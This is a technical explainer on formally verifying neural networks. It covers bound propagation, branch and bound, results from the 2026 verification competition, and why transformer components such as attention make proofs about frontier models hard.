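# Why frontier neural networks were never built to be formally verifiable

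## What does it mean to prove something about a neural network?

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a stated set. A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. A training algorithm, rather than a developer, sets the weights, adjusting them over very many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The finished function has no list of rules that a person could read and check, so people who want to use networks in aircraft, cars or medical devices have looked for ways to prove things about them.

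Proofs about ordinary programs are much older than proofs about neural networks. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces them to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small program always stops and outputs the factorial of its input. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) date the earliest method they know of for neural networks to 2001. It handled networks with a single hidden layer. Researchers could verify non-trivial networks only from around 2017.

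Today's verification tools work on small networks and narrow properties. They are far from working on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which have up to trillions of weights. This may be because developers made design and training choices for performance that ruled verification out. Verification may also be hard for any network of that size, whatever its design. Or perhaps there was little worth proving, and few people asked for proofs.

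### The verification problem

Proving something about a neural network f means showing that a property ψ of its outputs holds for every input x in a set X. The task is either to prove this or to find a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) fails. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that, in practice, verification programs ("verifiers") look for the counterexample. Bunel and colleagues stress that a proof requires the verifier to establish that no counterexample can exist, not just fail to find one.

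X and ψ together make up the specification. Albarghouthi writes specifications as computer scientists have long written them for programs, with a precondition that restricts the inputs and a postcondition that constrains the outputs. One of his examples is a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, which takes in speeds, angles and a distance and scores each possible manoeuvre. The aircraft follows the manoeuvre with the lowest score. The precondition is that the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while one's own is fast, and the postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives further examples, including a loan network whose decisions must not depend on gender or ethnicity and a small network that must give the same answers as the large one it replaces.

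Nobody can define a network's whole task mathematically. Albarghouthi calls a full proof of correctness unrealistic for tasks such as recognising cats, because there is no mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. Bollig remarks that anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network. Specifications therefore describe only some desirable feature of a network's behaviour.

Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. It is defined for one input x₀ that the network correctly assigns to class c, and a chosen perturbation radius ε. X is then the set of all inputs whose values each lie within ε of the corresponding value of x₀, written ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, and ψ requires that class c still receives the highest score. For a photograph, this means that no change of at most ε per pixel alters the label. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of that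 photograph, so ten thousand photographs require ten thousand separate verifications.

Verifiers usually reduce such a question to the sign of a single number. To show that class c scores higher than class j, they add a final layer that computes the score of c minus the score of j, and prove that its smallest value over X is above zero. Bunel and colleagues also use extra layers to encode linear inequalities combined with "and" and "or", so that one procedure can handle them all.

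### Two other things called verification

The word "prove" is also used when software checks the mathematical proofs and computer programs that language models now write, but this has little to do with proving how a network behaves. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules, so a mathematician can rely on the result without trusting the model. The guarantee covers only that output, and the same model may answer the next question with nonsense.

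Cryptographic verification concerns where an output came from. A company that sells access to a large model could secretly run a cheaper one instead. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for ruling this out. The provider commits to a set of weights θ, receives an input x, and returns an output with a proof that it equals f(x) computed with θ. The customer can check the proof with little computation and learns nothing about the weights. Related methods certify that a provider trained a model on the declared data or computed a test score honestly. None of these methods shows whether an answer is good, since a provider can also attach a valid proof to a harmful answer. Only a proof about f itself covers outputs that the network has not yet produced.

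### Proofs, tests and the reliability of verifiers

Developers normally evaluate a network by running it on examples kept back from training and counting the errors. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Even the inputs close to a single example are too numerous to test. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of test images, has 784 pixels. With 256 grey levels and ε = 0.1, each pixel can take up to 51 values, so the neighbourhood of one image contains up to 51⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with more than 1,300 digits.

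A better test searches for the worst input instead of sampling. Projected gradient descent, a common method, repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error while keeping them within the permitted range. But it can miss inputs that fool the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent from each of 10 random starting points on a small image classifier, with ε = 0.1, and the network still correctly labelled the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network output "two".

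A verifier can finish with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Completeness is possible in principle for a large class of networks, those whose only non-linear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Bollig proves that an algorithm can settle any specification for these networks that is written in linear inequalities, logical connectives and quantifiers. The difficulty is how long this can take.

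*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the field's annual contest weighs these virtues. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

Soundness is also limited in practice, because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results. Earlier editions of the contest accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints within a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as right. The 2026 rules removed the tolerance on inputs. Ladner and colleagues concede that results very close to the boundary can still depend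 on the details of the arithmetic.

### A worked example

Two neurons are enough to show how verifiers work. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the network's output be

z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU(a) is the larger of a and 0. A neuron is "on" when its input is positive, so that it passes the number through unchanged, and "off" when it outputs zero. The property to prove is z ≤ 2.5. For short, write a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. Trying a few points suggests that the property is true: (1, 1) gives 2, (1, 0) gives 2 and (0, 1) gives 1.

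The proof method that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation, which replaces every number with a range and passes the ranges through the network. Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its midpoint μ and half-width r. A layer with weight matrix W and constants d turns these into Wμ + d and |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. Here both inputs have midpoint 0 and half-width 1, and every weight is 1 or −1, so a and b each range over [−2, 2]. After the ReLU, each neuron's range is [0, 2], so their sum z lies in [0, 4]. The bound z ≤ 4 is correct but does not prove that z ≤ 2.5, so a verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown".

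z can't actually reach 4, because a and b would both have to equal 2 at once, which requires x₁ = 2, and x₁ never exceeds 1. The interval calculation allows it because it tracks each neuron's range separately and ignores that both neurons depend on the same inputs. This imprecision compounds with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread verification over several graphics processors, they had to use intervals instead of better bounds in part of the calculation. The substitution moved the final bounds by between 2.5 and 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by 750 or more with six layers.

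Linear bound propagation keeps the link between neurons. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a version named CROWN, from which a whole family of methods descends. CROWN encloses the curve of each neuron between two straight lines. If the input a of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then the line through the two ends of the curve never falls below it:

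ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2 this becomes ReLU(a) ≤ a/2 + 1, and the same holds for b. Adding the two bounds gives

z ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = (a + b)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x₂ cancels only because the bounds are still expressions in the inputs. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer, from the output back to the input. If a neuron's output has a negative coefficient in the next expression, the verifier needs a lower line for that neuron to bound the result from above. Any line αa with α between 0 and 1 is valid, but the choice of α affects how tight the bound is. In the example, slopes of 1 give z ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2, whereas slopes of 0 give z ≥ 0, which is exact. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

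A bound of 3 is still above 2.5. The remaining error comes from replacing a bent curve with a straight line, and removing it requires handling the bend directly. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines an unstable neuron as one whose input can be positive or negative over X. Both neurons in the example are unstable. Fixing each as on or off leaves four cases, and z is a linear expression in every case.

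| First neuron (a) | Second neuron (b) | z | Largest possible z |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

Every permitted input falls under one of these rows, so z ≤ 2 throughout, which proves z ≤ 2.5. Had the property been z ≤ 1.9, the point (1, 1) would have been a counterexample. (This network happens to allow a shortcut. Both neurons enter z with a positive sign, which makes z a convex function, and a convex function on a square takes its largest value at a corner. Four evaluations would have done. Networks with weights of mixed sign offer no such luck in general.)

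### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers combine fast bounds with case-splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first bounds the whole problem. If the bound doesn't settle whether the property holds, the verifier splits the problem in two, bounds each part, and keeps splitting any parts that remain undecided. If it finds an input that violates the property, it stops with that input as a counterexample.

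In the example, the procedure needs only three cases, fewer than the table. Suppose the verifier first splits on the first neuron alone. When that neuron is off, z = ReLU(b) ≤ 2 and the branch is finished. When it is on, the linear bound gives z ≤ a + b/2 + 1, which can reach 3, so the verifier also splits on the second neuron and gets a bound of 2 in both halves.

Splitting the inputs works too. Cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and at 0.5 gives three pieces with linear bounds of about 1.3, 1.8 and 2.4. Bunel and colleagues found input splits highly effective on small problems with few inputs but inadequate for large networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers. For those networks, they developed a rule for choosing the neuron split with the largest estimated improvement to the bound.

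Once the verifier has assumed that the second neuron is on, only inputs with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 matter, but plain bound propagation still computes bounds over the whole square. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes use of the assumption by adding a multiple β ≥ 0 of the quantity assumed to be non-negative to the expression being bounded. For instance, x₂ − x₁ can be as large as 2 over the whole square. With β = 1, the method adds x₁ − x₂, which cannot be negative in this branch. The sum is 0, so x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0 there. The calculation suits graphics processors, which can bound many branches at once, and Wang and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude over branch and bound with conventional linear-programming solvers. The tool built on this work, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 contest.

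The weakness of splitting into cases is that their number can double with each unstable neuron. Two unstable neurons gave four cases, and n can give 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for three hundred. Good bounds let the verifier close many branches long before it has fixed every neuron, but *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still describes the search tree as exponentially growing, and verifiers rely heavily on heuristics to prune it. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

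Bunel and colleagues point out that difficulty depends on ε as well as size. A wider neighbourhood makes more neurons unstable. In the example, if each input can move by at most 0.2 from the point (0.8, 0), a and b both stay between 0.4 and 1.2. Both neurons are then always on, and z = 2x₁ ≤ 2 follows without any splitting.

### Transformers

A frontier language model is a mathematical function in the same sense as the two-neuron network, but it has different parts and vastly more of them. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced and tested on machine translation.

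A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and includes information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, the model multiplies vectors together to score every token it may draw on, converts these scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the tokens' vectors in those proportions. The conversion uses the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The second part is a feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. It is similar to the worked example but has thousands of neurons. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax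 turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Developers train the model mainly by having it predict the next token of existing text. The training program feeds in a passage, looks up the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to reduce −log p. It does this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on example conversations, on ratings of its answers, and on tasks whose results a program can check. To write text, the system draws one token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs the model again.

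The same definition of verification applies to text, where X can be a set of texts and ψ a condition on the output. Albarghouthi, for example, specifies that a network that classifies a film review as positive should still do so after someone replaces words with synonyms. Verifying a property of a whole written answer is more involved, because the model runs once for every token and each run takes in the results of earlier runs.

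### What building for verifiability would mean

The next-token loss measures only how well a network predicts the next token. Two networks with the same loss can differ greatly in how many neurons are unstable over a given input set X, or in how fast the bounds widen from layer to layer, and ordinary training does not favour the one that is easier to verify. Building a network to be verifiable means choosing its architecture and training so that useful proofs about it become feasible.

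Gowal and colleagues wrote in 2018 of models that are "intrinsically easier to verify", and they describe two ways to train them. One adds a penalty for every ReLU that the bounds leave undecided, so that fewer have to be split into cases. The other, certified training, penalises the computed worst-case bound itself, so that the weights end up where quickly computed bounds are tight. A designer can also choose an architecture that leaves out operations that are hard to bound, or limit how much each layer may amplify a change in its input.

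Some networks are trivial to verify but not useful. One that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust at any radius. A ReLU network whose neurons are all stable over X needs no case-splitting, but on X it is just a linear function, which can express very little. The bends that force a verifier to split cases also allow a network to compute anything more interesting. The conflict is milder when X is a small neighbourhood, because neurons can stay on or off throughout the neighbourhood of each input and still switch between one input and another. The two-neuron example, for instance, is linear near (0.8, 0) and bent elsewhere. So a network can be non-linear overall and still be easy to verify near the inputs that matter, as long as the neighbourhoods are small enough.

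## How large are the networks that can be verified today?

The largest network in the 2026 verification contest is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants). The winning tool proved all 18 properties in the VGG-16 benchmark, but settled only 123 of 200 properties of two small transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which often depends more on how many inputs may vary, by how much, and which operations the network uses.

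### The 2026 competition

The contest's main track had 24 benchmarks, with a total of 467 networks and 3,373 problems, or instances. According to Ladner and colleagues, the participating teams voted on the benchmarks, and those with at least half the votes entered the main track. The organisers ran every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools used a machine with one graphics processor and 24 GB of graphics memory.

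The proposer of each benchmark set its time limits, which normally could total no more than six hours. The limit was 20 seconds per property for small sentence classifiers, 116 seconds for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and about 20 minutes on average for VGG-16. The average across the whole track was a little over two minutes. The results therefore show what one modest machine can prove or disprove quickly, and a team with more hardware and time could do more.

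α,β-CROWN, the winner, solved 3,164 instances, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. It also gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where ordinary searches rarely find them. Vibecheck, a verifier written by an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entrant, SuperSimple, searched for counterexamples and then tried bound propagation without any splitting into cases. It proved only 544 properties, so most of the winner's proofs needed more than one pass of bounds.

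Nearly a third of the instances behind α,β-CROWN's 94% rate concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. It solved all of these instances, and without them its rate is 91%. The α,β-CROWN team proposed three of the image benchmarks and left out cases that simple methods could already prove, which also affects the rate. Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, 77 came from the vision-transformer benchmark, which made up only 6% of the track. Nearly all the others came from image networks with thousands of inputs, including 22 from classifiers trained specifically to be provable.

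The contest has grown mainly in breadth. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported 16 benchmarks in the previous year's main track and seven ranked tools, with α,β-CROWN again in first place. The largest network that Ladner and colleagues list is still the one in the VGG-16 benchmark, which dates from 2022.

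### Why the number of parameters misleads

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on selected benchmarks, ordered by the size of each benchmark's largest network. "Inputs" means the numbers that a property can allow to vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | about 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
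| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Lattice networks (TLL) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

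The ACAS Xu benchmark has 45 collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 neurons in six layers. When researchers first verified them, individual proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them.

When a network has only five inputs, a verifier can divide up the input set. Cutting each input's range into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, and a graphics processor can bound the network's outputs on thousands of boxes at a time. Doing the same with the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph would give 10³⁰⁷² boxes.

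The image generators are easier to verify than their size suggests because they have only five inputs. Each one takes a distance and four random numbers, and draws the view from a car's camera with another vehicle at that distance. The benchmark joins the generator to a second network that estimates the distance from the picture, and the property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The picture has thousands of pixels, but the five inputs determine all of them, so up to 68 million parameters transform a set with only five dimensions. The lattice networks are a more extreme case, with only two inputs. The largest has 67 million parameters, many of them zero because the designers had to rewrite a branching structure as ordinary layers.

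VGG-16 takes in a full photograph, with 150,528 colour values, but the properties to be verified range from a change to one pixel to a change to all of them. In a convolutional network such as VGG-16, each neuron in the first layer depends on only a small patch of the image. If one pixel varies, nearly all of these neurons keep the same values, and a verifier has little to bound until later layers spread the change. A proof about one pixel covers only a tiny fraction of the possible photographs. α,β-CROWN also passed the much harder test of changing every pixel, but 18 instances are a small sample. Vibecheck solved 16 of them, two other tools solved 15 each, and no other tool solved any.

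Small networks can also be hard to verify. The drone benchmark has a network of 275 parameters, and the task is to prove that a controller stabilises a simulated quadrotor from any starting state in a given region. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true properties. The region is far larger than the neighbourhood of a single input, so the proof has to cover many different behaviours.

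Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called Relusplitter takes a network and a property and builds a second network that gives the same output for every input, but makes stable neurons unstable so that a verifier has more cases to consider. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, who wrote the program, entered a set of its networks as a benchmark. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances, whereas PyRAT, third in the contest overall, solved 94. Because the added difficulty comes from how the function is built, a designer may be able to do the reverse and build the same function in a form that is easier to verify.

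### The vision transformers

The α,β-CROWN team created the vision-transformer benchmark to encourage work on transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them as a language model treats tokens. The benchmark's two networks classify images from CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels and belong to ten classes. One network has two layers and divides each image into four patches, each 16 pixels wide. The other has three layers and uses 16 patches, each 8 pixels wide. Each layer has three attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention calculation that run in parallel.

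The team made these networks shallow and narrow because it expected transformers to be hard to verify. It also replaced layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales values using statistics of the current input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed statistics after training and is therefore linear. The team trained both networks mainly on deliberately disturbed images, and added a small penalty on interval bounds for one of them. The networks correctly label 59.8% and 62.2% of undisturbed test images, compared with 10% for random guessing.

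Each property asks whether the label stays the same when every colour value moves by at most ε = 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The team left out images that simple bounds could handle and those for which an attack with 1,000 random starts found a counterexample. Most of the remaining 200 properties are therefore probably true, though such searches can miss counterexamples. α,β-CROWN proved 123 within 100 seconds each, and Vibecheck proved 111. α,β-CROWN left the other 77 undecided, probably more because of the limits of its bounds than because of any weakness in the networks.

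The official results credit another tool, ACT, with all 200. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark is badly suited to confirming it. Nearly all known counterexamples were removed, so a verifier that wrongly declared every property proved would seldom be caught. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. Elsewhere in the contest, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. It also proved only 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 classifiers, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN.

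The largest language models with publicly downloadable weights have about a trillion parameters, roughly 13 million times as many as the larger of these vision transformers. At two bytes each, the weights alone take up 2,000 GB, more than 80 times the graphics memory of the contest machine. These models are only about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16, but VGG-16 has no attention layers. The vision transformers are closer in design to language models, but they leave out layer normalisation and handle at most 16 patches, while a language model may read many thousands of tokens.

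### From sentence classifiers to GPT-2

The contest's language benchmark, safeNLP, has no transformers to verify. One of its two networks detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other detects medical questions. A large language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. To build a property, the designers reworded a sentence in many ways, converted all the versions, and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier must show that the small network gives the right class everywhere in the box.

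α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662. Neither result covers the language model that produces the numbers. A rewording that the designers did not think of may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may correspond to no sentence at all.

Work on verifying transformers began a few years before the vision benchmark. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, credit the first method to a 2020 paper by Zhouxing Shi and colleagues, *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, which extended linear bounds to attention. In 2021 Gregory Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, which uses zonotopes to describe the possible values of a layer. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepT could prove no more than the 2020 method but was considerably more efficient.

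A zonotope is a set of points of the form

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₚgₚ, with every βⱼ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gⱼ are its generators. The two-neuron example from the previous section shows how a verifier uses one. With x₁ = β₁ and x₂ = β₂, the inputs to the two neurons are a = β₁ + β₂ and b = β₁ − β₂. The shared symbols preserve the link between the neurons, so a + b is exactly 2β₁. To pass a through its ReLU, the verifier encloses the bent curve between the parallel lines a/2 and a/2 + 1, and writes the uncertainty as a new symbol:

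ReLU(a) = a/2 + 1/2 + β₃/2.

Treating b the same way with a fourth symbol gives z = β₁ + 1 + β₃/2 + β₄/2, which is at most 3, the same upper bound as CROWN's. Each unstable neuron adds a symbol, so the description gets longer as the set passes through the network.

Several later projects on language models use the same representation. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes to certify fairness when words are replaced with synonyms, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the zonotope-based verifier CORA to language models. The second paper notes that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete. The developers of NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in the 2026 contest, have also proposed ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT-type models.

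Huang and colleagues returned to linear bounds. Their method lets the verifier adjust the bounds on the multiplications inside attention to suit the property being verified, instead of fixing them in advance. Of the instances in robustness tests that existing methods could not prove, it proved 85%. Its bounds were also tighter than those of existing methods, by a margin that grew with the depth of the network. Like its predecessors, the method is incomplete. Huang and colleagues write that complete methods do not yet scale to transformers the size of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

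Some recent results concern a larger model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 with 124 million parameters, 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether the model's top choice for the next token stays the same when its internal representation of the text changes slightly. The method builds a zonotope from the model's derivatives, which measure how fast each output changes with each input. Computing the derivatives of all 50,257 token scores was intractable, so the method tracks a smaller number of them together. It also handles BERT-tiny, a two-layer sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters.

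These certificates are weaker than proofs. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor, and the researchers sample inputs to check whether any break the claimed bounds. Across 450 combinations of text and radius, raising the factor from 1.5 to 2.0 eliminated the failures they had found. It also reduced the share of certified cases at a radius of 0.002 from 54% to 40%. Sampling can still miss an input that breaks a bound, whereas a sound verifier derives its error term mathematically and needs no such check. The experiment suggests that GPT-2's next token is often stable at this radius, but it doesn't prove this for every input in the neighbourhood.

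*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives strict guarantees for a much smaller object, a single attention head. Ataei fixes the head's weights, lets the vectors it reads vary within given sets, and bounds its output in one chosen direction, which could represent, for example, the head's direct contribution to the difference between two tokens' scores. He tested the method on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. With one input to the head held fixed, he could compute the exact worst case for comparison, and his bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

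The comparison matters beyond single heads because α,β-CROWN builds on the same bounds. Ataei points out that existing verifiers for attention give no guarantee about how loose their bounds are, so when one fails to prove a property, its user cannot tell whether the model is fragile or the bound is loose. His results show that the bound can account for much of the failure. They do not yet give a guarantee for the whole model, where the output of one layer's heads feeds the next.

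### Memory

A natural response to the size gap is to spread the calculation over many graphics processors, as developers do when they train large models. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried this with two processors in 2026 and found that the network's weights take up very little of the memory during branch and bound.

Most of the memory goes to α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, which set the tilt of each neuron's lower bounding line. The verifier stores a separate slope for each combination of neuron, quantity being bounded and branch, and it processes thousands of branches at once. For a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, the weights took 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Reducing the batch from 4,096 branches to 512 cut peak memory from 1,537 MB to 212 MB, but smaller batches mean more rounds to cover the same number of branches. The two-layer vision transformer from the contest needed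 1,020 MB, although its weights occupy 0.3 MB.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of dividing verification among processors. Tensor parallelism gives each processor part of every weight matrix and part of the bound calculation. On a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, computing good bounds for the neurons inside each split section would have required the processors to exchange data constantly, so the implementation used interval bounds there instead. As described earlier, this made the final bounds less precise. The error was no more than rounding with one split section, but about 2.5 or more with two and 750 or more with three. The bounds remained sound, but an error of 750 makes them useless for proving that one class scores higher than another.

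The alternative, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage. Each processor keeps part of every weight matrix, assembles a complete matrix when the calculation reaches that layer, and discards it afterwards. The bounds came out identical to the last bit. For a network with d layers of width h, a simple model of the peak memory is

(d + C)h² on one processor, and (d/P + 1 + C)h² on each of P processors,

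where C is the number of matrices of bound coefficients in memory at once. If d = 4 and C = 2, the peak falls from 6h² to 5h² with two processors, and no number of processors can bring it below 3h², because every processor still holds the coefficient matrices and one complete weight matrix. The measured savings on wide networks were larger than this model predicts, at 34% to 39%, partly because it leaves out some overheads of the single-processor program.

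Those savings disappeared in branch and bound. On the digit classifier, two processors needed 1,541 MB each, slightly more than one processor working alone, because each still held all the slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name splitting the slopes between the processors as the next step, and their results do not rule it out. A language model applies the same weights to every token, but each token produces its own values at the neurons and needs its own bounds. The memory for slopes would therefore grow with the length of the text as well as with the size of the model.

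## Which parts of a frontier model resist proof, and why were they chosen?

More memory would let a verifier process a larger network but would not tighten the bounds on any single operation. In the two-neuron example, every non-linear step was a ReLU, a function of one number with a single bend. A frontier model also multiplies and divides pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Huang and colleagues call this cross-nonlinearity and note that plain feed-forward networks lack it. It occurs in attention, in normalisation and in the gated activations of most current language models. Expert routing, text generation and rounding cause separate difficulties.

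### Attention

Vaswani and colleagues adopted attention largely to speed up training. Recurrent networks, the earlier standard, read a text one token at a time, so a processor could not work on all the tokens at once. Attention compares every pair of tokens in parallel. Each attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query with the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results. Vaswani and colleagues preferred this dot product to scoring pairs with a small network because processors multiply matrices very efficiently.

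In GPT-2 small, queries and keys have 64 entries, and the score is

s = (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + q₆₄k₆₄) / 8,

where 8 is the square root of 64. To bound s, a verifier has to bound products xy in which both factors vary. Let x have midpoint mₓ and half-width εₓ, and let y have midpoint m_y and half-width ε_y. With x = mₓ + εₓu and y = m_y + ε_yv, where u and v lie between −1 and 1,

xy = mₓm_y + m_yεₓu + mₓε_yv + εₓε_yuv.

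Only the last term is non-linear. Its minimum is −εₓε_y, so a linear lower bound can keep the other three terms and subtract εₓε_y. On average over the permitted values, this bound lies εₓε_y below the true product, and Huang and colleagues credit Shi and colleagues with showing that no linear bound has a smaller average gap. Huang and colleagues found curved bounds with an average gap two-thirds as large, but their verifier must replace these with tangent planes before passing the bounds to other layers.

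If all 64 products have the same half-widths, the gaps add up to 64εₓε_y, and dividing by 8 leaves a gap of 8εₓε_y in the score. With half-widths of 0.1 the gap is 0.08, and with half-widths of 0.5 it is 2. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each receives half of the attention. If the bounds allow each score to be off by 0.08 in either direction, each token's share can lie anywhere between 46% and 54%. With an error of 2, the range widens to between 2% and 98%, so the bounds barely constrain where the head attends.

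Part of this error comes from bounding the products separately. Suppose the query and the key can each move by a Euclidean distance of at most ρ. Any single entry can change by ρ, so 64 separate bounds give a non-linear term of up to 8ρ². But the 64 entries cannot all change by ρ at once. The dot product of two changes of length ρ is at most ρ², so the true term is at most ρ²/8, which is 64 times smaller. Ataei proves that methods that bound one operation at a time, including CROWN with any choice of slopes, add up separate worst cases in this way. His method bounds the products jointly, and halving the perturbation radius cuts its error to about a quarter, but it must solve a larger optimisation problem for each head.

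Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from the softmax. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, blame softmax attention for the slow progress in verifying transformers. Ataei argues that the softmax is well behaved and that the difficulty begins when the query varies, since he could compute exact worst cases with the query fixed.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solve the softmax step exactly for a verifier that has a separate range for each score. To find the lowest possible weighted average of the tokens' values, they sort the tokens by value, set the scores of the lowest-valued ones to the top of their ranges, and set the rest to the bottom. Only the cut-off point is unknown, so K tokens give K + 1 candidates to check instead of 2ᴷ. On a small network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with ε = 0.03 and 16 image patches, the method raised the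 share of correctly classified images they could prove robust from 20% to 78%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

So loose softmax bounds do matter. But Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method that starts from separate score ranges can do better. Further improvement has to use the links between scores, or between scores and values, which supports Ataei's emphasis on the products.

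Longer inputs made proofs rarer in their experiments. On synthetic attention problems, they could prove 18% of properties with four tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Looser bounds explain only some of this, because many of the properties had also come close to being false. Between 4 and 128 tokens, the average gap between the proved bound and the strongest attack grew only from 0.46 to 0.54, while the margin left after the attack fell from about 0.25 to 0.01.

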